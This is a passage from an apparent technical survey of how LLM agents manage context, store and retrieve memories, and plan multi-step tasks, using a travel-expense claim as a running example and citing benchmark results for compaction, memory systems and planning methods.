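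Suppose the travel guideline caps hotel costs at $500 a night, including taxes and fees. The four nights in Menlo Park cost $2,353.99, or about $588 a night, so the researcher can claim only $2,000. The agent reads the cap before it has seen the hotel bill, and it mentions only the account codes in its reasoning. By the time it fills in the form, the harness has deleted the guideline's text. The call that opened the guideline is still in the transcript, so the agent can tell that there was a guideline and open it again with one extra call. If it relies on its earlier reasoning instead, it claims $353.99 too much.

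Deleting whole rounds, including the reasoning and calls, removes even that trace. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) tested this on AppWorld, a benchmark of errands in simulated phone apps. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 84.1% of the tasks with its full history and 53.2% when the harness kept only the most recent part. On the hard tasks, its success rate fell from 69.8% to 18.5%.

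### Compaction

Compaction replaces the older part of the transcript with a summary. When the remaining space falls below a threshold, the harness pauses the task and asks a model, usually the agent's own, to summarise the history. The agent then continues from a new context:

```
Sₖ       =  summarise(F, Sₖ₋₁, Hₖ, Rₖ)
context  =  F + Sₖ + Rₖ
```

*F* is now the fixed text itself, *H* is the history since the last compaction, and *R* is the most recent part, which the harness keeps word for word. Each new summary *S* builds on the previous one, so a detail lost from one summary is missing from all later ones. Du calls the gradual loss of rare details "summarization drift". According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), a compaction removes 90 to 99% of the tokens.

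In the travel claim, the summary might list the account codes and receipts and end with "Next: enter the hotel, $2,353.99", but omit the cap. Nothing else in the new context indicates that there is a cap, so the agent enters the full amount and the form accepts it. No one notices the mistake until the finance office checks the claim, perhaps weeks later. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) notes that an agent cannot detect such errors from the compacted context alone.

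The timing of a summary matters too. Some harnesses summarize the context at fixed intervals, whatever the agent is doing. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a research run in which one of these summaries interrupted the model's reasoning and omitted four facts the agent had already verified, so the model had to guess.

*CompAct-Bench* measures how much summarizing an agent's history harms its performance. Chen and colleagues took 200 tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three and stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. One of twelve models then compacted the history to about 10% of its length, and the original agent continued from the summary. It completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve. The test is strict because the agent could take only as many further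 actions as the original run had needed. If it had to look something up again, it could run out of actions, whereas in ordinary use it would just finish later.

The damage from compaction depended on where the agent's progress was stored. In web research, success fell from 52.9% after an early compaction to 34.6% after a late one, since the evidence existed only in the transcript. In software repair, success rose from 64.0% to 86.1%, because the edited files were still on disk. An agent that picked up a software task three quarters of the way through, with no history or summary, still finished it 71.9% of the time. The travel claim lies between these cases, because entries already saved in the form survive a compaction but the reasons for them don't.

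Summaries also contain things that were never in the history. Min and Chen found instructions to record decisions or next steps, as well as facts, in 21 of 29 compaction prompts from widely used agents. They also examined 26,881 summary entries written by GPT-5.6 Luna with the prompt of the open-source agent OpenClaw. Of the exact identifiers, such as names and numbers, 3.4% had no source in the tool results or an earlier summary, compared with 67.7% of the open to-dos. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure followed a specific summary entry. One user wanted a copy of a habit log "except I did not meditate today". In the summary, this became a decision to leave meditation out, and the agent deleted the line instead of changing the answer to "no".

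Min and Chen's remedy is to have a second model delete every entry that lacks a source. With this filter, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 73.2% of AppWorld tasks in all three attempts, up from 64.3% without it, compared with 78.6% with the full history. The filter can't restore a missing hotel cap, since it only deletes entries. It also removes many correct entries, because those without a source were right about as often as those with one (90.6% against 92.2%).

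### Notes and to-do lists in files

An agent can protect important details by writing them to a file, which survives any change to the context. For example, Claude Code keeps a to-do list, and a Claude agent playing Pokémon used notes to track its objectives and explored areas over thousands of steps. In the travel claim, a line such as "hotel: max. $500 a night incl. tax" would be enough if the agent reads the file before it fills in the form.

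The agent loses whatever it leaves out of its notes. It reads the guideline before it has seen that the hotel was expensive, so it may copy the account codes and skip the cap. Notes can also go out of date. If the agent doesn't update them after the email that changes the claim, it may later treat an old amount as settled.

How much such notes help seems to depend heavily on the model. Anthropic had Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 play Slay the Spire, a card game in which the player builds a deck while climbing a tower. Access to lasting notes in files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 also reached the final act three times as often. Anthropic was testing its own models, and its announcement gives these ratios without the underlying scores or the number of games.

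### A fresh context for a subtask

The main agent can also hand a subtask to a sub-agent, a second run of the loop that starts with its own empty context. The sub-agent may read tens of thousands of tokens of receipts and web pages, but it returns only a short result, so the main agent's window fills much more slowly.

Here the missing information may never reach the main agent. If the main agent asks for "the account codes in the travel guideline", the sub-agent reads the whole document and returns the codes, but leaves out the cap because the main agent didn't ask about it. The sub-agent knows only what its assignment contains, so it may not realise that the trip included an expensive hotel.

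Xia and colleagues compared several remedies on three sets of research questions. The accuracy figures are averages over all three sets, and the last column gives the tool calls per question on BrowseComp.

| Method | Accuracy, Qwen3.5-397B (%) | Accuracy, GLM-4.7 (%) | Tool calls, Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 54.4 | 51.8 | 21.7 |
| Drop tool results before the last three rounds | 60.1 | 59.9 | 40.5 |
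| Compaction at a set length | 59.3 | 60.4 | 57.7 |
| Both | 62.9 | 60.2 | 46.8 |
| Sub-agents | 64.9 | 57.5 | 57.4 |

Every method beat the full history, while in Min and Chen's tests on AppWorld every form of shortening lowered the success rate. The tasks probably explain the difference. The AppWorld runs were short, with contexts that peaked at about 13,000 tokens, so the agent had little to gain from a shorter history and could lose details. A long search contains many failed attempts, and with these out of the context, the models kept looking instead of giving up. As a result, they made about twice as many tool calls or more and often reached the limit of 100 rounds without an answer. Of the four methods, sub-agents worked best for Qwen3.5 and worst for GLM-4.7, perhaps because a model has to be good at dividing up work to benefit from them.

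### Paging between the window and a store

MemGPT (Packer et al., 2023) borrows an idea from operating systems, which move data to disk when main memory runs short and bring it back when a program needs it. MemGPT treats the context window as main memory and adds two outside stores, a searchable record of past exchanges and an archive that it searches by similarity of meaning. The model uses tool calls to move text between the context window and these stores, such as one that adds a fact to the part of the window that is always kept and another that searches the archive.

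Paging keeps the full guideline in the archive, so in principle nothing is lost. The agent can find the amount of a cap in seconds, but only if its context window still indicates that a cap exists. Otherwise it has no reason to search, and it files the same wrong claim as it would after a bad summary. Paging therefore works best when a short index of the archive's contents stays in the window.

### Training models to manage their own context

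The remedies described so far rely on fixed rules or on instructions in the prompt, but developers have also begun to train models to manage their own context. Du describes Agentic Memory, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to store, retrieve, update, summarise and discard information. The model learned to summarise before its context was full. ACM, which Min and Chen list, trains agents to edit their context with tools and to fetch discarded material from an outside store.

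*CompactionRL* (2026) includes compaction in the training runs. When the context is nearly full, the model writes a summary and continues from it, and training then adjusts both how the model acts and how it summarises. It is hard to tell which summary deserves the credit or blame. *RECAP* (2026) points out that the final reward judges only the run as a whole, while the effect of one compaction depends on many later actions and perhaps on further compactions. If an agent working on an expense claim compacts its context three times and fails because the second summary left out the hotel cap, all three summaries receive the same low reward.

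## How agents store and retrieve memories

An agent that files a travel claim in March can use what it learned to file another in June only if the harness saved that information outside the model and retrieves it when needed. These saved records are the agent's long-term memory.

### The life of a memory

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, divide the life of a memory into formation, evolution and retrieval. In the notation of the agent loop, where *M* stands for the stored records, *o* for the latest observation and *g* for the goal, these are

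```
M′ₜ    =  form(Mₜ, φₜ)
Mₜ₊₁   =  evolve(M′ₜ)
mₜ     =  retrieve(Mₜ, oₜ, g)
```

During formation, the agent extracts whatever may be useful later from the output of its latest step (φ), such as a tool result or a piece of reasoning. During evolution, it adds the new record to the store by merging duplicates, resolving conflicts and deleting what has little value. During retrieval, it selects the records *m* that go into the next prompt.

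In the travel claim, formation might reduce the long guideline to a one-line note of the hotel cap. If the store already holds such a note, evolution merges the two. In June, the agent retrieves the note and uses it to work out how much of the new hotel bill it can claim. Some systems retrieve only once, at the start of a task, and others retrieve before every action.

Du points out that fixed rules for these operations, such as deleting records after a set number of days, are predictable but do not adapt to what the agent is doing.

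### Forms and contents

A store can take several forms, and the form determines which questions the agent can put to it.

| Form | How the agent finds a record | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Reads it or searches for words | People can read and correct it | Takes many tokens to read |
| Embeddings | Compares meanings as numbers | Works with millions of records and different wording | Finds what is similar, not what caused what |
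| Database | Sends an exact query | Precise filtering, editing and deletion | A designer has to define the fields in advance |
| Graph | Follows links between records | Connects facts from different occasions | A missing link can hide a record |
| Program code | Searches descriptions, then runs the program | The agent can repeat a procedure without rewriting it | The program may not suit a changed situation |

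An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. Most systems use embeddings as an index to records stored in another form, since the model still needs to read the text itself.

An agent's memories can be episodic ("the user corrected the date format on 5 January"), semantic ("the user prefers day/month/year") or procedural (a program that reformats dates). In Du's version of this example, the agent infers the preference from three separate corrections. Du notes that inferring facts from events usually depends on rules written by developers or periodic summaries by a model, and that both are fragile.

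The survey by Wang and colleagues gives examples of how agents handle duplicate memories and full stores. GITM, a Minecraft agent, collects successful action sequences for each subgoal. Once it has five for a subgoal, a language model condenses them into one plan. RET-LLM overwrites the oldest entries in its fixed-size store. This is simple, but it would delete an employee number saved on the first day before a parcel-tracking number saved yesterday, even if the employee number is still needed.

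### Choosing what to retrieve

Wang and colleagues summarise common retrieval methods in one rule:

```
m*  =  argmax  [ α·recency(q, m) + β·relevance(q, m) + γ·importance(m) ]
        m ∈ M
```

Here *q* is the query, which may be the task or the agent's current situation, and *m** is the record with the highest total. The weights α, β and γ determine how much each score counts. A record's importance doesn't depend on the query.

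Suppose an agent needs to look up the cap on hotel spending. Its memory store contains last year's policy page and an email from today that changes the cap. The policy page closely matches the query, while the email mentions the cap along with other topics.

| Record | Recency | Relevance | Importance | Relevance alone | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's email | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | **2.1** |
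| Last year's policy page | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | **0.9** | 1.4 |

An agent that ranks memories by relevance alone (α = γ = 0), as many do, retrieves the old page and applies the wrong cap. With all three weights set to 1, it retrieves the email. It would retrieve the old page only if relevance had more than about 3.3 times the weight of each of the other two scores.

Equal weights can also make the agent retrieve the wrong memory. Suppose it now needs the account code for airfare, which hasn't changed for a year. The old list of codes scores 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3, for a total of 1.3. A reminder from this morning that claims are due on Friday scores 1.0, 0.4 and 0.3, for a total of 1.7, so the agent retrieves the reminder. Doubling the weight on relevance gives the right result in both cases, but a designer has to set the weights before knowing what the agent will need.

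Agents usually retrieve several records at once, so the old and new caps may both reach the model, which then has to work out which one applies. Dates on the records make this much easier.

### Generative Agents

The equal weights come from *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Park and colleagues simulated a small town with 25 inhabitants, each played by GPT-3.5. Every inhabitant has a memory stream, a list of everything it has perceived or done, in plain sentences such as "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries". Each entry also records when the agent created and last retrieved it.

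The agent scores entries as follows:

- **Recency** is 0.995 to the power of the number of game hours since the last retrieval. It falls to 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week, and each retrieval resets it to 1.
- **Importance** is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives when it creates the entry. Cleaning a room received a 2 and asking someone out on a date an 8.
- **Relevance** is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the entry and the query, a measure of how closely the two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

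The program rescales each score so that the lowest in the store is 0 and the highest is 1, and then adds each entry's three scores. The highest-ranking entries that fit go into the prompt.

Observations alone do not help an agent much with questions that require judgement. When Park and colleagues asked one agent, Klaus, whom he would like to spend an hour with, he had only observations to draw on and chose Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he often passed but hardly knew. They therefore added reflection, in which the agent draws general conclusions from its memories. An agent reflects when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. The model reads the latest 100 entries and writes three questions that can be answered from them, such as what Klaus is passionate about. The agent retrieves entries for each question, and the model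 writes up to five conclusions, citing the entries that support each one.

The agent adds these conclusions to its memory stream, so later reflections can build on them. With reflection, Klaus concluded that he was dedicated to research, recognised that another student, Maria, shared this interest, and chose her instead. The stream also contains the agent's plans, which keep it from, for example, eating lunch three times in a row.

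To test the design, Park and colleagues interviewed the agents after two simulated days and had 100 people rank the answers by how believable they were. They compared the full agent with versions that had access to fewer kinds of memory, and with people who had watched an agent's life and answered in its place. They converted the rankings into scores using TrueSkill, a rating system for games.

| What the agent could retrieve | TrueSkill rating |
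|---|---|
| Observations, plans and reflections | 29.89 |
| Observations and plans | 26.88 |
| Observations only | 25.64 |
| A person answering for the agent | 22.95 |
| Nothing | 21.21 |

Observations account for about half of the 8.68-point gap between the full agent and the one without memories, reflections for about a third, and plans for the rest. All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the bottom two rows. The evaluators judged whether answers were believable, not whether they were correct, and the people in the comparison were crowdworkers with no special skill at playing a part. The test probably understates the value of memory, because the restricted versions received memories that an agent with the full design had accumulated over the two days.

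### Voyager's library of skills

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes a Minecraft agent that saves and reuses programs. GPT-4 proposes a task, such as making a stone shovel, and writes code for it. If the code fails, the model revises it using the error messages and the state of the game. Once a separate call to GPT-4 confirms success, the agent stores the program in a library, indexed by an embedding of a short description. For a new task, the agent drafts a general approach, searches the library with that draft and adds the five closest programs to the prompt. New programs can call old ones, so a complicated skill may need only a few new lines.

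The table shows how many rounds of prompting the agent needed with and without the library, averaged over the successful runs out of three per task. In the last four tasks, the agent kept its library but started with nothing else in a new world.

| Task | With the library | Without the library |
|---|---|---|
| First wooden tool | 6 | 7 |
| First stone tool | 11 | 9 |
| First iron tool | 21 | 29 |
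| First diamond tool | 102 (one run of three) | none within 160 |
| New world: diamond pickaxe | 19 | 36 (two runs of three) |
| New world: golden sword | 18 | 30 |
| New world: lava bucket | 21 | 27 |
| New world: compass | 18 | 26 |

Voyager's skill library made little difference for the first tools, when it was almost empty. It helped more with later tasks that build on earlier ones, and without it the agent found new items more slowly in the later stages. The skills also helped a different agent, AutoGPT, which failed all twelve runs in the new world on its own but completed four with Voyager's library. These are small samples from 2023 models, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers.

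### Learning when to overwrite

Neither system had to deal much with facts that change. Mem0, a memory system from 2025, has a model choose whether to add, update or delete a record, or do nothing, for each new piece of information. The model follows instructions in its prompt and can choose badly. *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang et al., 2025) gives the example of a user named Andrew who adopts a dog named Buddy and later mentions adopting another named Scout. A model that hadn't been trained for this task treated the news as a contradiction, deleted Buddy and added Scout. It should have updated the record to "Andrew adopted two dogs, Buddy and Scout".

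Yan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to choose the operation. After each choice, a second model answers a question from the resulting store, and the reward *r* is 1 if its answer exactly matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. In one version, the trainer samples several operations for the same situation and compares their rewards:

```
Aᵢ  =  ( rᵢ − mean(r) ) / std(r)
```

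Suppose the model tries four operations for Scout, and the question is how many dogs Andrew has. Updating the record and adding a new one both lead to the correct answer, "two", while replacing Buddy and doing nothing both lead to "one". The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Training therefore makes the two successful operations more likely (*A* = +1) and the other two less likely (*A* = −1). Training doesn't favour the tidier update over the addition, because both produce the right answer.

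Yan and colleagues also trained the second model to pick out the useful records from 60 retrieved ones. For training, they used only 152 questions from LoCoMo, a test based on long conversations. Another language model judged the answers on the rest of the test and gave the scores below.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, without training | 45.7 | 53.3 |
| Training by imitating GPT-5 | 58.8 | 61.1 |
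| Reinforcement learning | 62.7 | 61.5 |

Training clearly helped, but copying a stronger model gave most of the same gain. Reinforcement learning added four points for Llama and almost nothing for Qwen. Its practical advantage is that it requires no examples of correct memory operations.

### Updates that keep the old record

A reward based on an agent's answers can miss important differences in what the agent stores. *Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions* (Xiao, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user named Mia who changes jobs. The agent later receives an unconfirmed report that she has been promoted. It gives the same answer about her current position whether it discards the report or keeps it for checking. If confirmation arrives later, only an agent that kept the report can connect the two.

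The MemTact system treats each update as a transaction with a defined effect on three lists: accepted facts, pending claims, and a history that includes rejected claims.

| Operation | New claim | Existing record |
|---|---|---|
| Append | Accepted | Unchanged |
| Revise | Accepted | Moved to the history |
| Ignore | Discarded | Unchanged |
| Reject | Kept in the history as rejected | Unchanged |
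| Defer | Kept as pending | Unchanged |

During training, the program carries out all five operations on copies of the same store and compares each result with the correct one, so the model learns what an operation does to the store as well as its name. On a test of 542 updates, MemTact produced exactly the right store 66.4% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the best of five other methods. Of the records it wrote to the accepted list, 25.3% didn't belong there, compared with 28% to 34% for the other methods. All the methods used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so a stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes. In runs of 200 updates, every method became less accurate as earlier mistakes stayed in the store.

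The system in *Hindsight is 20/20* (Latimer, Boschi and colleagues, 2025) sorts memories into four linked networks, which hold facts about the world, the agent's own experiences, summaries about people and things, and the agent's opinions. Each opinion has a confidence score that new evidence can change. Records also include both when something happened and when someone mentioned it, so the record of a June email about a rule that took effect in April has both dates.

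Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents*, also change the store after each use. Their system, REALM, is a graph in which each link has a weight between 0 and 1. After answering a question, the model adds, strengthens or weakens links among the records it retrieved, so that records that were useful together become easier to find together. If it strengthens a link of weight 0.6 with confidence 0.5, the weight rises by half of the remaining 0.4, to 0.8.

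### What the memory tests measure

The two most widely used tests in this research are LoCoMo and LongMemEval. LoCoMo has 1,986 questions about conversations that each run to about 600 turns and 26,000 tokens, spread over many sessions. Some questions require one fact, while others require combining several facts or depend on dates. LongMemEval has 500 questions about a user's past chats with an assistant, including questions about preferences and about facts that have changed. In its common version, LongMemEval-S, each question comes with a chat history of about 105,000 tokens.

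In a paper whose lead authors work at the company Vectorize.io, Latimer and colleagues reported scores of 91.4% on LongMemEval and 89.6% on LoCoMo in December 2025. REALM scored 65.1% on LongMemEval and 76.0% on LoCoMo in September 2026, but it used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Its accuracy on LongMemEval also varied widely by question type. REALM correctly answered 88.9% of the questions about updated facts but only 36.7% of those about preferences. Another system, MAGMA, reached 73.3% on the preference questions.

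Scores from different papers are hard to compare even when the papers use the same model. With GPT-4o-mini on LoCoMo, Song and colleagues list Mem0 at 64.6% and a system named A-Mem at 56.6%. *Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence for Long-Term Memory QA* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists them in the opposite order, with Mem0 at 61.7% and A-Mem at 64.2%. One likely reason is that Song and colleagues left out questions that have no answer.

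Both tests are also less demanding than months of use. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, found that 94% of LoCoMo's questions and 85% of LongMemEval's need evidence from at most two sessions. Facts in LoCoMo never change, and those in LongMemEval change at most twice. Their own test, Memora, simulates ten users over a week, a month or a quarter. The quarter-long version contains nearly 2,000 sessions and about 1,170 changes to what the agent should know, and 37% of those changes are updates or deletions.

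Memora's score also penalises the use of outdated information:

```
score  =  max( 0,  P − λ·(1 − F) )        λ = N_forget / (N_present + N_forget)
```

*P* is the share of required current facts that the answer contains, and *F* is the share of outdated facts that it correctly leaves out. Each *N* is the number of facts of one kind. If an answer should contain three current facts and omit one outdated hotel cap, but contains all four, then *P* = 1, *F* = 0 and λ = 1/4, so the score is 0.75, whereas a test that checked only for the current facts would give it 1.

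A-Mem's score on questions about stored facts fell from 71.8 over a week to 40.8 over a quarter, and Mem0's fell from 40.4 to 19.9. No system scored above 11 over a quarter on questions that required combining facts. Models without a memory system, including GPT-5.2, scored at most 27.5 on stored facts because they could use only as much of the history as fit in their context windows. They did better on recommendations, where a plausible guess can earn points. Over a quarter, GPT-5.2 scored 53.4 on recommendations, compared with 45.6 for the best memory system. The memory systems all ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, so the comparison probably understates how much memory helps.

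### Full history, plain search or a memory system

When the history fits in the context window, the agent can read all of it. Deng and colleagues compare this option with search and memory systems. Their system, MERA, splits conversations into single facts and searches them repeatedly. After each search, a model checks which results help to answer the question and adds them to a small graph, which guides the next search. The table gives accuracy with the open model Qwen3-30B and the number of tokens language models used to build the store. Deng and colleagues ran only IRCoT, LightMem and MERA themselves.

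| Method | LoCoMo (%) | LongMemEval-S (%) | Tokens to build the store, LongMemEval-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 74.9 | 54.8 | none |
| Plain search, one round | 67.0 | 60.8 | none listed |
| IRCoT (alternates search and reasoning) | 62.3 | 55.5 | none |
| Mem0 | 43.3 | 39.5 | 962,000 |
| A-Mem | 56.1 | 65.2 | 1,865,000 |
| LightMem | 61.6 | 67.3 | 32,000 |
| MERA | 77.4 | 71.3 | 421,000 |

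On LoCoMo, giving the model the full conversation beat all but one of the memory methods in the table. A conversation of 26,000 tokens is easy for the model to read, and a memory system can lose details when it extracts facts. On LongMemEval-S, where histories are four times as long, several methods did better than full history. Latimer and colleagues found an even larger difference there. Their system raised an open 20-billion-parameter model's score from 39.0% with the full history to 83.6%. Memory systems may have less of an advantage with the latest models, which are much better at finding stated facts in long inputs.

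Whether a memory store saves tokens depends on how many questions the agent answers from the same history. Building A-Mem's store used almost 18 times as many tokens as reading the history once. Building MERA's used four times as many, and each answer uses tens of thousands more. If each answer used 30,000 tokens, then by the sixth question MERA would have used fewer tokens in total than rereading the history for every question.

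A simpler alternative is to save the transcripts in a folder and let the agent search them. Deng and colleagues did not test this, but they did test plain search and IRCoT, which also need no elaborate store. Plain search scored higher than Mem0 on both tests, and higher than A-Mem and LightMem on LoCoMo. IRCoT, which searches repeatedly, scored lower than plain search, which suggests that repeated searching alone is not enough to improve accuracy. When Deng and colleagues replaced MERA's graph and its related record-keeping with a plain list of evidence, accuracy dropped to 63.0% on LoCoMo and 55.1% on LongMemEval-S. An agent searching a folder would probably also benefit from keeping track of what it had found and what was still missing.

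### How memories go wrong

Old records do the most damage when they still look relevant. Uddin and colleagues examined 25 wrong recommendations by the best memory system for that task and traced 16 to outdated information. One user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the agent still suggested a historical biography. The problem grows as records accumulate. Across the three kinds of task, the average penalty for outdated information rose from 18.2 points over a week to 29.5 over a quarter. Deleting old records would avoid some of these errors, but an agent may need them to answer questions about the past. An agent that marks the old hotel cap as replaced and keeps the date can still check a claim from last year.

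A wrong generalisation can do more harm than a wrong fact, because the agent applies it to new cases. Suppose the finance office rejects two claims because they lack a signature, and both happen to contain taxi receipts. An agent that saves the lesson "taxis are not refundable" will leave valid expenses out of every later claim. It may never discover the mistake, since claims without taxis provide no evidence against the rule. Something similar happened to Isabella, an agent in Park and colleagues' simulated town. Other agents kept suggesting ideas for her party, including a Shakespeare reading, and she later said she was very interested in literature, which wasn't part of her character.

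*Generative Agents* cites the records behind each conclusion, which at least lets someone check a lesson. Hindsight separates opinions from facts, which makes a lesson easier to revise. It is unclear how often agents save wrong lessons, because the questions in LoCoMo, LongMemEval and Memora are mostly about people and events, not about how to do a task.

An agent can also fail to find a record that is correct and up to date. In Park and colleagues' simulated town, an agent named Tom remembered that he wanted to discuss the election with Isabella at her party but wasn't sure that there was a party, because he had retrieved one memory and missed the other. One search may not be enough, since a question often lacks the words that would lead to the evidence. For example, "Can I claim the whole hotel bill?" doesn't mention a cap or the guideline. On LoCoMo, MERA's first search found 55.5% of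 the evidence and later searches raised this to 80.5%, which left about a fifth missing.

Partial retrieval is especially harmful when an answer depends on several records. It contributed to all 25 of the reasoning errors that Uddin and colleagues examined. In one example, a user had logged several expenses against a monthly budget and asked about its status. The agent answered that spending was within budget but did not calculate how much was left.

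## How a goal is broken into steps

Filing a travel claim takes several actions, so an agent has to divide the job into steps and put each step after the ones it depends on.

### Plans, subgoals and dependencies

A plan is a sequence of actions that should lead to a goal. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, use the definition from automated planning, an older branch of AI. A task has a starting state *s*₀, a set of goal states *G* and a function γ that gives the state each action leads to. An action's preconditions are whatever must be true before the agent can take it. If they don't hold, γ is undefined. A plan of *T* actions is valid if

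```
sₜ = γ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)  is defined for t = 1, …, T,   and   s_T ∈ G
```

Submitting an expense form, for example, has the precondition that no required field is empty.

A subgoal is an intermediate result, such as a full set of matched receipts. A dependency exists when one step needs the result of another. Decomposition splits a goal into subgoals, and those into smaller ones, until the agent can carry out every remaining piece. For the travel claim from OSWorld 2.0, this might give:

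```
File the travel claim
├─ 1  Gather the facts
│    ├─ 1a  Read the travel guideline                   needs nothing
│    ├─ 1b  Read the receipts and e-tickets             needs nothing
│    ├─ 1c  Find the employee number and cost centre    needs nothing
│    └─ 1d  Match the receipts to bank charges          needs 1b
├─ 2  Prepare the claim
│    ├─ 2a  Work out account codes and amounts          needs 1a, 1d
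│    └─ 2b  Fill in the form and attach documents       needs 1c, 2a
└─ 3  Review and submit                                 needs 2b
```

The agent needs the guideline before it fills in the form, but not before it reads the receipts. Steps 1a, 1b and 1c can therefore run in parallel, while the others have to wait for an earlier result.

*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) describes the shape of a plan by its depth, the number of steps in the longest chain of dependencies, and its breadth, the total number of steps divided by the depth. The longest chain here is 1b, 1d, 2a, 2b, 3, so the depth is 5 and the breadth is 7/5 = 1.4. Running steps in parallel would shorten the job from seven rounds to five. Some models group steps in this way without a separate planner. In *MCP-Cosmos* (2026), an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 made about 30 tool calls per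 task in 14 rounds, or 2.1 per round.

### Two orders of work

An agent can write the whole plan before it acts, or it can choose each action after seeing the result of the last one:

```
full plan:       (a₁, …, a_T)  ~  π( · | g)
step by step:    aₜ            ~  π( · | g, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)
```

Several early methods make a plan before starting on the task. Plan-and-Solve replaces "Let's think step by step" with an instruction to devise a plan and then carry it out. In least-to-most prompting, the model lists simpler subproblems and solves them in order, reading its earlier answers each time. *Understanding the planning of LLM agents* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes HuggingGPT as a controller for other models. HuggingGPT splits a request into subtasks and notes the dependencies between them. It then picks a specialised model for each subtask, such as an image classifier,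 and writes the final response.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ReWOO*, found a way to plan with values that the agent doesn't have yet. A planner writes every step at once and gives each result a placeholder. For the hotel bill, such a plan might read:

```
#E1 = Read[travel guideline]
#E2 = Read[hotel receipt]
#E3 = FindCharge[the total in #E2]
#E4 = Calculate[the part of #E2 allowed by the cap in #E1]
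```

A worker runs the tools and fills in the placeholders without calling the planner again. A second call to the model, the solver, then writes the answer from the plan and the evidence.

| Method | The model reads | The model writes | Model calls for *n* steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-and-Solve | The task, then its own plan | A plan, then the solution | 2 if planning and solving are separate calls |
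| Least-to-most | The task, then each subproblem with earlier answers | Subproblems, then an answer to each | 1 + *n* |
| HuggingGPT | The request, the available models, the results | Subtasks, choices of model, a response | 1 to plan, 1 to respond, and more to choose models |
| ReWOO | The task, then the plan with its evidence | A full plan, then the answer | 2 |
| Step by step (ReAct) | The task and everything so far | The next action | About *n* |

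These counts leave out any tools that are language models themselves.

Fewer calls save tokens, because a step-by-step agent rereads its growing context on every call. ReWOO reads only about 2*F* + *dn* tokens over *n* steps, where *F* is the fixed part of the prompt and *d* is what each step adds. For ten steps with *F* = 1,000 and *d* = 300, that is 5,000 tokens, compared with 23,500 for a step-by-step agent.

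A full plan depends on guesses about what the agent will find. ReWOO's placeholders can stand for an unknown value, such as the hotel total, but not for an unknown step. If two documents contradict each other, the worker carries on because the plan contains no step for asking the user.

Step-by-step planning can react to such a surprise, but nothing in its design keeps the model working toward the overall goal. Huang and colleagues warn that the model may drift from that goal over a long run. For example, an agent that spends forty calls matching bank charges may fail to get the cost centre it still needs.

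### Comparing the two orders

In the first comparisons, which are now dated, planning ahead worked better. Xu and colleagues compared ReWOO, which plans ahead, with ReAct on six public question sets, using GPT-3.5 Turbo and the same tools for both. On HotpotQA, ReWOO answered 42.4% of questions correctly with about 2,000 tokens per question, and ReAct answered 40.8% with about 9,800. Across the six sets, ReWOO was between 0.4 and 7.2 points more accurate. But on one set of trivia questions, the model scored 80.6% without tools and only 66.6% with ReWOO, so the tests partly measured how well each method handled unhelpful tools.

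Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also tested older models because many planning prompts date from before reasoning models. They wrote 50 tasks in ordinary language, such as stacking blocks or assigning hospital beds, and checked every action against a hidden formal model. Forty of the tasks had a solution. Asking a model to sketch subgoals first, as in Plan-and-Solve, raised GPT-4o's success rate from 57.5% to 75.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 45.0% to 65.0%, but lowered the smaller Flash-Lite's from 25.0% to 22.5%. None of these changes was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

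The best step-by-step agent, GPT-4o with ReAct, solved 40.0% of these tasks, against 77.5% for the same model when it reasoned first and then wrote a complete plan. The setting can't explain the gap, since an agent could have written a full plan in its reasoning and then carried it out. Instead, the agents committed to one action at a time and checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions. They also rarely noticed when no valid plan existed. However, the test suited full plans, because nothing was hidden or random and a single impossible action ended the run.

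The gap in accuracy is smaller with newer models. Otani and colleagues compared full-plan and step-by-step agents using four models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, on about 3,000 questions about databases and Wikipedia. Their full-plan agent wrote a new plan only when a tool call returned no valid result. It was about as accurate as the step-by-step agent, for both simple and complicated plans, but still used only a third to a half as many tokens.

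Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-defined tasks. This limit matters because an agent that replans only after errors can miss a change in the task. When the new email changes the travel claim, no tool call fails, so such an agent would submit the old amount, which the form still accepts.

### Mixed designs

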